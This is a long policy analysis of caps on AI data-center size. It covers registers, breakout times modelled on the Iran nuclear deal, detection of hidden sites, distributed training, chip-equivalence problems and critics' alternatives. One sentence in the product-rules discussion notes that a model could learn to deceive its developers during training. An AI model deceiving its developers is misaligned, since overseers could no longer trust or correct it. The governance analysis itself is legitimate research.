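Supporters can reply that no government can enforce a cap without first knowing where the sites are. MIRI's draft treaty, which also contains prohibitions, depends on a register too. Building a register takes time, and a government that waited for evidence of danger would have to find the sites and restrict them at the same time. A registration requirement also makes hiding a site an offense in itself, so inspectors who find an unregistered cluster can act without first proving what its owner was computing.

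I have no good answer to this reply, but it justifies a register only for facilities at or above the size of the cap.

A site just under the American threshold could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in less than six hours. At 16-bit precision, it would have more than 6,000 times as many chips as the draft allows outside monitored facilities. The executive order's register would have been almost useless for enforcing a cap that low, and even the European threshold is about 20 times too high. To keep a strict cap possible, a government would have to register small clusters now, including some in universities and ordinary offices. That register would cost far more than one covering 15 technology companies.

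## Limits set by how long a violation would take to catch

Inspectors need to find an illegal cluster before its owner finishes training a dangerous model. Some people would therefore choose a limit based on its breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from what the rules permit to a dangerous AI. That time would have to be long enough for inspectors to catch and stop the violator. An essay published online in September 2026 makes this argument for AI, using the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as its model.

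The essay calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years, even for a skilled and well-funded team. Under its definition, an AI is dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or carry out a biological attack, for example by helping someone create a new deadly virus.

The author mainly wants to be confident of one year, which should give slow-moving governments time to react. The target is longer than that because nobody can predict AI progress well. If officials' estimate is too high by a factor of three, an estimate of three years still leaves them one year, while an estimate of one year leaves only four months. The author admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary.

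### A better model or more chips

Breakout time depends on the best permitted model as well as on the number of chips. In the essay's example, a pause that allowed OpenAI's GPT-6 and N chips per owner might have about the same breakout time as one that allowed Anthropic's less capable Fable 5.0 and 2N chips. Governments could choose between better models and larger clusters. The essay gives no value for N, and the two-to-one ratio is only an illustration.

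By the author's estimates, the best existing models already fail the test. The author expects AI companies to reach full self-improvement within one or two years at the current pace, and suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. But models that anyone can download are only six to eight months behind, and no government can recall them. Deleting the leading models would therefore raise the breakout time to between 18 and 32 months at today's speed, and only a limit on chips could reliably add the rest of the time the test requires.

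### How the Iran deal produced one year

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. American officials thought it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The negotiators wanted to extend this to at least a year and hold it there for ten years. They agreed on three main limits:

- For 10 years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.
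- For 15 years, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, about a quarter of what it would need to make one bomb.
- For 15 years, it could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent. A bomb needs about 90 percent.

A rough calculation shows how these limits produced about a year. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making the uranium for one bomb from natural ore takes roughly 4,700 units, and a stock at the permitted maximum already represents about 800 of them. Each old centrifuge did about 0.8 to 0.9 units a year, so the breakout time was

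3,900 units ÷ (5,060 centrifuges × 0.8 to 0.9 units a year) ≈ 10 to 12 months.

Iran would also have needed some time to reconfigure its equipment. In the essay's version for AI, chips correspond to centrifuges and the best permitted model to the stock of enriched uranium. The Iranian numbers came from physics that both sides accepted, so negotiators could trade one limit against another and calculate the result.

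The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later openly exceeded its limits. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. The essay blames politics rather than the deal's design, which seems fair, since nobody defeated the deal by building a secret plant. But a long breakout time only gives governments a warning, and they still have to act on it.

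### Where uranium and AI differ

The essay points out that AI progress speeds itself up, because each new model helps researchers build the next one. Enriching one batch of uranium does nothing to speed up the next. In both cases, though, someone who starts most of the way there finishes quickly. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, for example, takes about two-thirds of the work of reaching 90 percent. The bigger difference is that nobody can calculate how much work separates a given AI model from a dangerous one.

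*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if AI systems can already automate AI research, breakout times could be very short even with limited computing power, so countries might have to delete their best models and go back to weaker ones. It also says that verifying the deletion appears difficult. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, where officials could weigh it, but a laboratory that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have a copy elsewhere.

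The world already has millions of AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with a large stock of them could break their proposed agreement and build a superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues instead propose keeping the chips and relying on inspections and the threat of force, because they want people to go on using existing AI.

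Dismantling data centers without destroying the chips would delay a violation much less than destroying the chips would. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months.

Another weakness of the essay's limit is that N caps the number of chips any one owner may hold, whereas the Iran deal's limit of 5,060 centrifuges applied to the whole country. A government that decided to break the agreement could seize the chips of every company on its territory and connect them. To guarantee a breakout time against a state, the limit would have to apply to the total number of chips in that state.

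An open violation of this kind may be the greater danger. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together, cites an estimate that such a deal has a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. The post puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or threatening to, at about 20 percent. Plan A deals with collapse by making chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so neither could defend them for long against the other. Each side would destroy its chips as it left.

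AI is easier to control than uranium in one respect, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while several countries can make centrifuge parts. ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year, according to the essay. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concluded that with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of checking an AI agreement would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The main obstacle is the existing stock of chips, which inspectors have to find first.

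### How small a site can inspectors find?

The treaty commentary on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives the MIRI team's estimates of how hard it is to find sites of different sizes. A site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. At 1,000 chips the difficulty is unclear, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory separately reached similar conclusions for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

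| H100-equivalents | MIRI's estimate | What a satellite sees | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Large cooling towers beside a small building | About 10 MW, like several hundred other data centers |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | About 1 MW, like thousands of other sites |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | About 0.1 MW, like millions of businesses |

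The clearest sign of a 10,000-chip site is cooling equipment that is unusually large for its building. Such a site fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1,000-chip site can use common air-cooled units, so it would not show this sign.

The published error rates come from very few small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program by Joshua Clymer for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They give no false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how many unnecessary visits inspectors would have to make. They also caution that their 10,000-chip threshold is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to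 find smaller sites.

Researchers who use only public sources may miss large data centers. Epoch AI said its search could miss many data centers below 100 megawatts (roughly 50,000 H100s), which might together hold a significant amount of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Electricity records have a similar problem. A constant 10-megawatt load is unusual, but aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have one. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. An inspector would have to visit a suspicious site to learn what it does. The method also becomes less useful as chips improve. Computing per watt grows about 1.6 times a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so the same 10 megawatts could power the equivalent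 of 16,000 H100s after one year and about 26,000 after two.

Investigators can use sales records to find chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder but that about a million chips might still be unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and those sales would be the hardest to trace.

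#### Sites that someone is hiding

All these estimates become less reliable if the owner is a government that wants to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could then rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be hard to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find data centers underwater or otherwise well hidden. A secret site might not need the electricity grid, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts and 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

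The Plan A post cites an estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. Half a percent of 20.2 million chips is about 100,000, the size that the MIRI team calls easy to find. Both estimates can be right only if the project splits its chips among smaller sites or hides them unusually well. MIRI's figures are best read as estimates for commercial data centers, since a determined state could probably hide more.

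Inspectors have better evidence about sites they already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the best disguise its researchers found for a training run was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, and that it required 93 percent more computing.

### Finding the largest sites first

Scher and colleagues would have governments bring clusters under monitoring in order of size. Their timetable starts on the first day of the agreement.

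| Clusters above | Deadline | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run, or slightly before. The deadlines seem to be based on how fast inspectors would need to be, which may be much faster than they could be in practice. To meet the early deadlines, governments would have to know about clusters above 1,000 before the agreement began. During the first ten days, they would also question people who build data centers, check the sales records of server makers and investigate every site with unusual power use, including smelters and desalination plants.

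The website's commentary describes a slower alternative, in which governments would declare sites above 100,000 chips within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30 days. A site with 50,000 H100s could then stay undeclared for 40 days, but it would need only about 23 days to perform 10^26 operations. The commentary also concedes that any staged plan gives states more opportunities to hide chips.

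The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise permit every site too small to find. Whether that is safe depends on what could be trained at such a site before anyone found it.

### Two hidden sites

Suppose one secret site has 1,000 H100s and another has 10,000. Under MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, the smaller site's effective speed is

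1,000 × (1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 0.50 = 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s,

and the larger site is ten times as fast.

| | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to 10^24 FLOP | 11.7 days | 1.2 days |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 years | 117 days |
| FLOP after 10 days | 8.6 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| FLOP after 24 days | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| FLOP after 90 days | 7.7 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| FLOP after one year | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

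With 16-bit arithmetic, both sites would take twice as long.

No inspector has yet searched for a secret AI site under a treaty, so any detection time is a guess. MIRI's target for detecting a site of 1,000 chips is ten days. The 24-day figure comes from the Iran deal, which gave Iran up to that long to let inspectors into a suspicious site after a formal request. MIRI's draft would require countries to update their chip registers every 90 days, and the September essay calls for a guaranteed reaction time of a year.

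If a run of 10^24 FLOP is dangerous, inspectors would probably be too late to stop one at either site. Even if they suspected the smaller site on the day it opened, its owner could finish two forbidden runs during a 24-day dispute over access, and the larger site's owner could finish twenty.

If the danger starts at 10^26 FLOP, inspectors have a realistic chance of catching a violation in time. After a year, the smaller site would have done less than a third of that computation. Inspectors would have to find and stop the larger site within 117 days, which seems possible for a commercial site but doubtful for one that a government had hidden well.

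The same arithmetic gives a rough value for the N that the essay leaves blank:

N = dangerous total ÷ (speed per chip × utilization × breakout time).

For a breakout time of two years, N is about 1,600 H100s if the dangerous total is 10^26 FLOP, and 16 if it is 10^24. For three years, the numbers are about 1,070 and 11. If 10^24 is the right total, MIRI's limit of 16 chips already gives the breakout time proposed in the essay. These values of N are upper estimates, since a violator who started from a strong permitted model or had better methods would need less computation.

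A smaller site takes longer to train a dangerous model but is harder to find. A limit set by breakout time works only if a site can be small enough to train slowly and still large enough to detect. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a limit of 1,000 to 1,600 chips falls where MIRI considers detection uncertain, so better inspections might make it enforceable. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit has to be so low that inspectors could not reliably find violations, so it would need a different justification.

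### How likely does detection have to be?

Anyone who expects inspectors to catch a violation may never attempt one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have both paused AI development and must decide whether to resume in secret. Under the paper's assumed payoffs, a 32 percent chance of discovery within 12 months is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

In Gan's model, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of catching it within the year, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either would agree to pay for. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact numbers matter little. Someone who thinks a single secret success could be catastrophic should want much better detection than deterrence requires.

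### Lowering the limit over time

Breakout time can shrink during a pause even if nobody cheats. In Gan's example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival. Both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. After a year, the weaker country could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months. An inspection system that took ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough when the pause began but too slow a year later.

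Under the September essay's proposal, the authority that runs the pause could therefore tighten the rules at any time. If the best permitted model were 20 percent more capable than the one before it, and someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority might order companies to delete the newer model and return to the older one. If someone instead released a model above the permitted level for anyone to download, deleting other models wouldn't help much, so the authority would reduce the number of chips each owner could hold.

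Officials could lower the limits in MIRI's draft too, but each reduction makes enforcement harder. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a limit of 1,600 chips would have to fall below 100 within about two and a half years to keep the same breakout time, and a violating site could then fit inside a shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as limits fell, searches for hidden sites would be the first method to fail. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring chips in known facilities would stay effective at lower limits, because inspectors can check each chip however small the limit is. Chips that report their own location and activity would help, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that advanced versions would take a few years to develop and install widely. Expert estimates for hardware that rival states could trust range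 from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

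## The case against limiting site size

Critics of facility limits argue that the size of a site has little to do with how dangerous its AI is, so even perfect enforcement would achieve little. They also argue that a company can train one model at several small sites, and that a chip's rated speed is a poor guide to its usefulness.

### Does more computation mean more danger?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of computation, so governments can't justify any particular threshold. Her criticism is of training thresholds, but it also applies to facility limits derived from them, such as MIRI's.

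Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. In one public ranking, the average score of the best models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters rose from 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. She credits better data and training methods, along with techniques that add little or nothing to the count of training computation. Comparing models by parameter count exaggerates the point somewhat, because a small model can still take a lot of computation to train if it learns from enough text.

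A FLOP count also leaves out much of what makes a model safe or dangerous. If two models were trained with the same number of operations and only one had safety training, a threshold would treat them alike. Hooker finds a similar problem in Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. One model exceeded the threshold sixfold but did not appear clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, and a developer could have avoided the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

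Her criticism looked stronger after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The model reasons at length before it answers and does better with more computing time per question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at math and coding, although SB 1047's threshold almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. A growing share of all computation also goes to running models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that running models takes about four times as much computation as training them.

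Extra computation during use can make up for less training, but only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a legal threshold might match one above it if its owner used enough computation on each answer. But many current methods plateau, so most of a 100,000-fold increase in computing power might be wasted on a model at GPT-4's level. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), researchers increasingly agree that training thresholds are useful as a first check but aren't a sufficient regulatory system on their own.

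Companies still act as if scale matters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that they were committing another $500 billion to AI hardware when Hooker renewed her argument in a later essay. This spending is evidence of what they expect to be profitable, but it provides little evidence about danger.

The best reply to Hooker is that facility limits are better suited to this shift than training thresholds are, because running a model also takes chips. By Aguirre's estimate of what GPT-4 needed, 16 H100s could run between one and sixteen copies of it at human speed. Running ten thousand copies would take far more hardware, however little computation went into training the model.

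A site's size also limits how much training it can do in a given time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Atlanta data center could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Officials who knew only the site's size couldn't tell whether its owner was doing 23 such runs or a single larger one. But they would know that a site a thousandth as large would need more than three years to complete one run the size of GPT-4's.

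If small models that anyone can download become dangerous, only an extremely low cap could stop people from running them. Hooker's argument is therefore much stronger against a cap of 100,000 chips than against one of 16.

### One model at several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to train a model without a single large site. A big company can link its own data centers, or many people can pool their chips over the internet.

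Companies already train single models across several sites. Google trained its Gemini model this way, according to *multicluster training*. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a private fiber network that lets Microsoft's data centers in the two places work on the same model. Microsoft spread them out because land and power are limited in any one place.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a larger example, with 10 gigawatts of computing divided among 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each site processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The sites then combine their results before starting the next batch. Processing a batch takes about 4.8 seconds and exchanging the results about 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about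 $410 million, less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed for the buildings.

At the same prices, a company facing a 100-megawatt cap could replace a site the size of Colossus 2 with 13 smaller ones. If they stood 50 kilometers apart in a ring, linking them would cost about $100 million, or 0.7 percent of the cost of the buildings. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because a network adds equipment that can fail, complicates the software and needs permits in several states. These drawbacks probably wouldn't deter a company if a cap left it no alternative.

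#### Training over the internet

People who pool their chips over the internet have a harder problem because their connections are slow. Chips training one model normally update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains, but a typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits per second. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such connections with the usual method would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

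Researchers have found ways to send much less data. In one, called DiLoCo, each participant trains a separate copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the accumulated changes. Participants can also send only the largest changes, or round them to fewer bits. These methods reduce the model's quality, and the reduction grows with the number of participants. Using eight participants instead of one is like losing a third of the training computation, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single site.

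Epoch AI concludes that slow connections probably won't stop AI training over the internet from reaching the frontier, but that organizers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. In December 2025, the largest active network was about 300 times slower than a leading AI data center. Training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

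Past projects suggest how large such networks could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached a speed that would produce about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the total used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could build an AI site capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

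The largest training run known by late 2026 to have been carried out over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest runs of mid-2025. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The model scored 67.1 percent on a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this is a low standard.

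Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, and their owners could join or leave at any time. The run was 63 percent as efficient as one on H100s in one place.

| Internet run | Hardware | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 participants with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 |
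| Covenant-72B | At least 8 B200s per participant | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards | 2.6 × 10^22 |

All three runs used more than 10^22 FLOP, the total above which MIRI's draft would require approval and monitoring. But each INTELLECT-1 participant had only half as many chips as the draft allows outside monitored facilities. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so a Covenant-72B participant with eight B200s could have met the draft's chip limit by removing one.

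Large companies may also come to need less private fiber. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a method in which each group of chips keeps training while a central program combines whatever updates have arrived. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, dividing the chips into 16 groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 percent. The experiments on real chips used only thousands of them.

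*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that developers used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The executive order's definition of a cluster required links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and MIRI's draft requires more than 25 in total. Sites training one model together might therefore not count as a single cluster under either definition.

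#### Can a law prevent splitting?

Supporters of limits can reply that splitting a training run across sites is expensive and hard to hide. At 63 percent efficiency, a developer needs about 1.6 times as much hardware. A developer who trains over the open internet has to recruit strangers, and a company with 13 data centers has 13 sets of power lines and cooling equipment that inspectors could notice.

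The cost of splitting computing across several sites would do little to deter a large company, which can build its own network to connect them for less than 1 percent of its construction budget. A per-site cap would work better if the law were written so that companies gained nothing by splitting. The federal moratorium bill counts connected sites with the same owner as one. MIRI's draft also limits each training run wherever it takes place, and its ban on research into more efficient training would presumably cover better ways of splitting a run.

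If lawmakers used network speed to decide which sites count as connected, they would have to keep lowering the threshold as methods for training AI across sites improved. A threshold of 2 gigabits per second would already be below the speed of some ordinary business internet connections. A limit on each owner's total number of chips would avoid this problem.

Splitting also becomes less practical as the cap falls. Under a cap of 16 H100s, a company would need 6,250 locations for 100,000 chips, and Epoch AI notes that the small delays at each site start to matter when there are thousands of sites. The objection largely holds against a simple cap of 100 megawatts per building, but it is much weaker against MIRI's proposal, which combines a very low cap with a limit on training.

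### Chips with the same speed on paper

A limit measured in H100-equivalents would treat NVIDIA's H200 as identical to the H100, because the two have the same rated speed. But the H200 has 76 percent more memory and reads it 43 percent faster.

The difference matters most when a chip is running a model. To produce each token for a single user, the chip generally has to read the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so the most an H100 can produce is

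3,350 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes ≈ 48 tokens per second.

NVIDIA designed a third chip, the H20, for sale in China under American export rules. Its rated speed is 15 percent of the H100's, but it reads memory faster.

| Chip | Rated speed (trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Most tokens per second for one user | Chips allowed under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents |
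|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 3,350 | 48 | 16 |
| H200 | 990 | 4,800 | 69 | 16 |
| H20 | 148 | 4,000 | 57 | 107 |

A set of 107 H20s would have eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s, and both would be within the limit. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each read of the model from memory then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again.

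Chips also differ in how fast they can exchange data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same speed for AI arithmetic but less than half the bandwidth between chips in a server. Avraham and colleagues recount that the slower links led DeepSeek to divide the work among its chips differently. The company still produced a model near the state of the art, so good engineering can make up for at least some of the lost bandwidth.

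New chip designs may make rated speed even less informative. Groq's chips store data on the processor itself and can move 150 terabytes a second, about 45 times as much as an H100.

This objection supports choosing a better unit more than it supports having no limit. A regulator could test each type of chip and publish a conversion rate, or set separate limits on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, which are both already factors in American export controls. But test results would depend on the software, and companies would argue over them, whereas anyone can look up a chip's rated speed.

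The error for training may be no larger than the error from differences in utilization, which can vary threefold between sites. An eightfold error is serious for running models if the limit is meant to be as strict as 16 chips.

### What the critics would limit instead

Critics have proposed limits on other things, but officials would still need to know something about sites to enforce them.

| What the law would limit | What officials would need to know about sites |
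|---|---|
| Total holdings of each owner or country | The owner and chip count of every site, including small ones |
| Training runs | Which sites could take part in a run, and what their chips are computing |
| Uses of chips | What the chips are doing at all times |
| Developers' conduct | Little for companies that report honestly, but a lot to find those that don't |

A limit on a company's total holdings would stop it from evading a cap on site size by building 13 small sites. But it would not stop hundreds of owners from pooling their chips, as in the training runs conducted over the internet. An AI company could also rent all its chips from ten providers, so the law would have to count rented chips toward the customer's total.

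A limit on training runs applies no matter how many sites are used, but it has the weaknesses Hooker describes. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody has settled what to count. A law would have to specify whether to include failed runs, or the computation another model used to write the training data. Their paper misstates SB 1047's training threshold as a speed.

Hooker would keep thresholds but adjust them automatically to cover a fixed percentile of the models released each year. This would keep them up to date without new legislation, but they would cover about the same share of models every year, however dangerous those models were. She would also combine computation with other measures in an index of risk.

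Rules on how computers are used could allow weather forecasting on a large cluster but forbid training a powerful model on the same machines. Inspectors would need much more access to enforce these rules than to count chips. Rules on AI products would not require site inspections, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that they would come too late for some dangers. A model could learn to deceive its developers during training, before it had any users. Product rules can also burden far more people. Under one Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment of the algorithm that chose who saw the ad.

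Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI, much as governments regulate banks. In their example, the rules would apply to anyone spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The rules could then cover security, testing and internal use of models as well as training. Companies might split into subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts already have ways to deal with that.

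However, at MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, $1 billion buys 32,000 of them, almost enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Ball and Ramakrishnan say lawmakers could choose a different amount, but concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become dangerous. A developer that hid its spending would also escape the rules unless officials found its chips.

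### The case for building more

Some people would oppose a limit even if site size were a good measure of danger, because they want more computing capacity in certain countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the countries that host AI data centers will influence who controls AI and what values it reflects. They want democracies to lead, partly because they think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures and cause catastrophic accidents. They consider the American lead fragile, although in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters and China had 14 percent.

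Using a financial model, they estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, about $441 million. They therefore want governments to speed up permits and grid connections. They say their aim is to shift the balance toward democracies, not to accelerate construction worldwide.

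This is a strong argument against a freeze in the United States alone, since China could keep building with its own chips. It is much weaker against a treaty that also bound China, because the treaty could preserve the democracies' lead. A cap on each site would reduce total capacity less than a freeze would, since companies could build more sites. Some smaller sites might open sooner than large ones, because, according to Epoch AI, American grid operators take over 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts.

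Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that a clear lead would reduce the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. That would help only if the leading companies used the extra time to be careful, but competition among them could keep them racing.

Governments can speed up construction and still keep a register, however. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments offer faster approval to developers that meet conditions such as using clean energy. Another condition could be reporting the number of chips at each site, which would cost a developer far less than a year's delay.

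## The numbers on one scale, and how they change over time

The published limits on facility size range from 8 to about 101,000 chips when converted to H100s. The conversion depends on assumptions about cooling, utilization and numerical precision, and the results go out of date as chips and algorithms improve.

### Converting a limit

The 20-megawatt figure in the federal moratorium bill shows all the steps. The bill counts a site's whole electrical capacity, so the calculation has to start by removing cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI assumes that total power is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. At the midpoint of 1.3, a 20-megawatt site has about 15.4 megawatts for its computers. An H100 needs 1.45 kilowatts of that, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so the site can hold

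15,400 kW ÷ 1.45 kW per chip ≈ 10,600 H100s.

At 16-bit precision, their combined rated speed is

10,600 × (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

For training times, the calculation follows MIRI in assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. Switching to 8 bits doubles the speed and the utilization halves it again, so the effective speed is also 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The site reaches 10^24 FLOP in

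10^24 FLOP ÷ (1.05 × 10^19 FLOP/s) ≈ 95,000 seconds, or 1.1 days,

and 10^26 FLOP in 110 days.

Data from a real site support the power figure. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* lists Colossus 1, the older sister site of Colossus 2, at about 200,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025. Epoch AI separately put the site's power needs at around 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The treatment of cooling makes more difference, because if the bill counted IT power alone, 20 megawatts would power about 13,800 H100s, 30 percent more.

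### The limits side by side

The table uses the same assumptions for every limit. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, all the durations would be two and a half times as long.

| Proposal | Stated limit | What it triggers | H100-equivalents | FLOP/s (16-bit) | IT power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | 8 chips | Monitoring | 8 | 7.9 × 10^15 | 12 kW | 4 years | 400 years |
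| Aguirre, 2024 | 10^16 FLOP/s | Cap on one AI system | 10 | 10^16 | 15 kW | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring | 16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 23 kW | 2 years | 200 years |
| EU energy directive, 2023 | 500 kW of IT power | Yearly energy reports | 345 | 3.4 × 10^17 | 500 kW | 34 days | 9.3 years |
| New York act, 2026 | 1 MW | Efficiency goals | 530 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 770 kW | 22 days | 6 years |
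| Draft US export rule, 2026 (withdrawn) | 1,000 chips | Prior approval | 1,000 if H100s | 9.9 × 10^17 | 1.5 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^18 FLOP/s | Permission to keep computing | 1,010 | 10^18 | 1.5 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| New York act, 2026 | 5 MW | Wage and clean-energy rules | 2,650 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 3.8 MW | 4.4 days | 1.2 years |
| Federal bill, New York act and Maine bill, 2026 | 20 MW | Freeze | 10,600 | 1.05 × 10^19 | 15 MW | 1.1 days | 110 days |
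| New York order, 2026 | 50 MW | Freeze on permits | 26,500 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 38 MW | 11 hours | 44 days |
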